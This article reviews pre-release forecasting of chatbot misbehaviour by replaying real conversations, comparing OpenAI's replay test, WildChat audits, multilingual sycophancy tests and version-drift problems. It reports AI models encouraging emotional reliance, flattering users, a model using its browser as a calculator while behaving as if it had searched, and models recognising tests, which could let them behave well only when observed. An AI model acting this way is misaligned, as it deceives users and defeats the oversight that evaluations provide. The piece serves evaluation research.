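OpenAI already relied on challenging prompts, real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave, when making launch decisions. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the replay test on nine kinds of disallowed content. Where the rate in real use changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the replay test correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

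Those 13 cases come from three model changes, and only four concern GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded predictions. The replay test was right in five cases where the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. But three of the five involved extremism, where the challenging prompts had produced no failures from any model and so couldn't show a change.

A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the replay test predicted the direction of change correctly 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

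Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically be about 15 or 7. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is expected because some behaviours are always far more common than others, so even last year's rates would correlate well with this year's.

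A tougher comparison for the replay test is with the assumption that the rates of behaviours will not change. For GPT-5.4, the test's forecasts were closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall. They were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
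|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts were too low for the two behaviours most like sycophancy. Emotional reliance was three times as common as predicted. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected a slight improvement.

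The method's best success and worst failure both involved calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. When the researchers later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, their automated search found this behaviour, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. It was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during this period, so the automated search was tested on only one example. For GPT-5.4, the method's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

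To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Any gap between those replies and the originals had to come from the test setup, since the model and conversations were the same. The setup explained most of the largest errors. Without the error it added, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can fix a test setup more easily than it can predict how people's conversations will change.

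OpenAI's researchers publicly registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026 and revised them on 20 April, after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the replay test. With the corrections, the replay test outperformed estimates based on the challenging prompts on six of nine behaviours, down from eight.

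### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the user never answers the new model, and every earlier reply in the conversation comes from the old one. If the new model is warmer, people may confide in it more, ask it for more reassurance and return to it more often, but a replay will show none of this.

Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns. That may hold for a single piece of hateful text, but emotional reliance develops over many exchanges. Tests of sycophancy would need to check longer conversations separately.

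Testing models that use tools poses a different problem, because a model free to delete files or send messages on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. In tests with coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the results of such actions. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, once the imitating model had the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only access to online services.

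Testing can also miss very rare behaviours. OpenAI doesn't expect its test to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Even if a behaviour occurred at exactly that rate, there would be a 37% chance of finding no example in 200,000 replays.

OpenAI now publishes replay forecasts with some of its models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a loose threshold for statistical significance, so about one in ten categories would appear to change by chance.

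According to the same document, OpenAI had changed its method too much for a fair check of its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The company plans to make such checks a priority. Until it checks the GPT-5.5 forecasts, readers cannot tell whether they were right, which removes much of the reason for publishing them.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can often distinguish a test from real use, and a model that recognised a sycophancy test could answer frankly there and still flatter its users. Replayed real conversations give fewer clues. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a particular name often showed that a conversation was a conventional test.

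This advantage may shrink as models change. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so Astra may simply mention tests more often than they do. The replayed tasks also used simulated tools, which makes them harder to make realistic than a chat about a quarrel.

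Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on those tasks, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. The second figure makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test, but Astra could have recognised a test without writing that down.

Outside testers had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra. The model's output referred to being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Low sycophancy scores call for the same caution when a model could recognise the test as a test.

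### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders who can't replay private ChatGPT conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of one million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether these old chats could predict how OpenAI's recent models behave.

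In one study, researchers had five models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies for 19 behaviours, and compared the rates with those in private traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and about one in twenty was off by more than a factor of 11.

Williams and colleagues compared WildChat with recent private conversations for three models. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with the private conversations. Comparisons based on WildChat were right about which of two models had the lower rate of a behaviour 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider could use WildChat to spot a large problem, but would often misjudge a small difference between models.

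The estimates were much worse for behaviours involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such behaviours as for the rest. Elsewhere they give an average error of only 3.6-fold for eight behaviours, including those six, so the two figures must use different kinds of average.

WildChat may also be a poor source for sycophancy tests. In about two thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one or two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A model can only abandon a correct answer after the user objects to it, which takes at least two messages from the user and often more.

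External researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where a grader needs to know whether the model hid doubts from the user. A grader looking for insincere praise would face a similar problem.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged the replies without any definition of what counted as misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

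The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Although anyone can replay WildChat, only a model's developer can check the results against private traffic. Since WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, estimates based on it may be less accurate for other companies' chatbots.

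### Audits across languages

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models for sycophancy in 38 languages. They wrote prompts on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and gave each prompt two fixed answers, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. Two volunteers per language checked the machine translations.

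The models didn't write anything. For each answer, the researchers calculated

score = (1/N) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes, and N is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by N keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The researchers counted the model as sycophantic if the agreeing answer had the higher score. The study used 188,100 prompts per model, for a total of more than 1.1 million comparisons.

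| Model | 19 languages with plenty of training text | 14 languages with less | 5 languages with very little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Spanish and Chinese are in the first group, Hindi and Tamil in the second, and Khmer and Lao in the third. Every model chose the agreeing answer more often in the third group than in the first. The increase was nearly the same for neutral topics as for dangerous ones. Qwen's increase, for example, was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on the most dangerous.

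Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure of safety training to carry over between languages. A simpler explanation is that the models didn't understand the text. A model that picked between the two answers at random would score 50% on every topic, and most of the rates in the third group are close to that. Random picking can't explain why some rates for dangerous topics exceeded 70% in languages such as Khmer and Lao, but a model that understood little might still tend to pick whichever answer used more familiar words.

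The researchers could distinguish poor comprehension from a habit of agreeing by testing whether each model understood a prompt before counting its choice. Either way, a Khmer speaker may get a chatbot that can't be relied on to correct a mistake. But a developer would add more Khmer training text to fix poor comprehension, and improve the labels to fix a habit of agreeing.

Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 were little or no more sycophantic in the second group than in the first. The study attributes this to their training data and their tokenisers, which split words in some Indian languages into fewer pieces. It describes this as causal evidence, but languages whose words are split into many pieces also tend to have little training text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tokenisation from that of training data. The study also tested only finished models, so it can't show what preference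 tuning contributed in any language.

The method also can't be used on the leading commercial chatbots, because their developers don't release the probabilities it needs. An auditor would instead have to collect the chatbots' written answers and either pay people to judge them or use another model.

### Audits across versions

Commercial chatbots are hard to track across versions because their developers can change them at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that an outside audit's findings can become outdated without the auditor noticing, since the provider controls both the model and the information about it. Its analysis of providers' documents covers several ways this can happen, including a provider returning a different model under the same name.

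A model's results can vary even when its name and settings stay the same. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on four dates with the same questions and setup. At low reasoning effort, its accuracy ranged from 71% to 87%. Some of that variation may be chance, but a researcher who tested one version in March and the next in June could easily mistake a difference that large for the effect of new training.

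Auditors can reduce this risk by testing both versions on the same day and mixing their questions in random order. The tests in *Auditing a Moving Target* presented different pitches to a model in a fixed order, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the pitch or from a change in the model during the run. Once a company withdraws the older version, outsiders can't run the comparison and have to rely on saved answers from that version.

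Developers can also choose better test questions than outsiders. Huang and Cai tried to identify the 20% of questions on which the finished Tülu 3 70B yielded most under pressure. Of the questions they selected using the model's own checkpoint after DPO, 90% were in that group, compared with 50% using a sister model and 20% using random selection. An outside auditor of ChatGPT or Claude has no such checkpoint and would need many more questions to find the same weaknesses.

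OpenAI is also better placed than outsiders to observe over-refusal. Its system card for Astra reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and adds fewer judgmental caveats, while handling harmful requests more safely. Publishing both results is better than publishing safety scores alone, but OpenAI made these measurements itself. The outside tests described in the same document, by Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, mainly covered deception, sabotage and cyberattacks.

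### What companies have to disclose

Much of the official guidance on monitoring is voluntary. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, which calls for plans to monitor AI systems after deployment, collect users' feedback and respond to incidents.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the authorities, and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Both duties concern severe events, so a gradual rise in flattery would probably not trigger them. Neither law gives independent researchers a right to see samples of users' conversations.

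OpenAI has also set its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports can alert other developers to a problem, but they can't show how common it is, and under a voluntary scheme the company decides which cases to publish.

Companies have good reason to keep users' conversations private, but they can still publish most of what outsiders need to check a forecast. They can share their definition of sycophancy, how they drew the sample, how often the grader makes mistakes, the forecast and the later result without revealing anything a user wrote. OpenAI came close to this for GPT-5.4. It registered its forecasts publicly, so readers can see when it revised them and which errors it corrected.

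Auditors could also write their own definition of sycophancy and ask the company to apply it to replayed conversations and return only the counts. They would still have to trust the company to draw a fair sample and test the model it releases, unless they could inspect the process on the company's computers.

A newer version of WildChat would let outsiders run more of these tests. It would need longer conversations, more recent uses and volunteers who speak many languages. People who agree to publish their chats may avoid the personal subjects on which chatbots flatter most, so developers would have to compare the dataset with the private conversations on their own services and publish how much the two differ.
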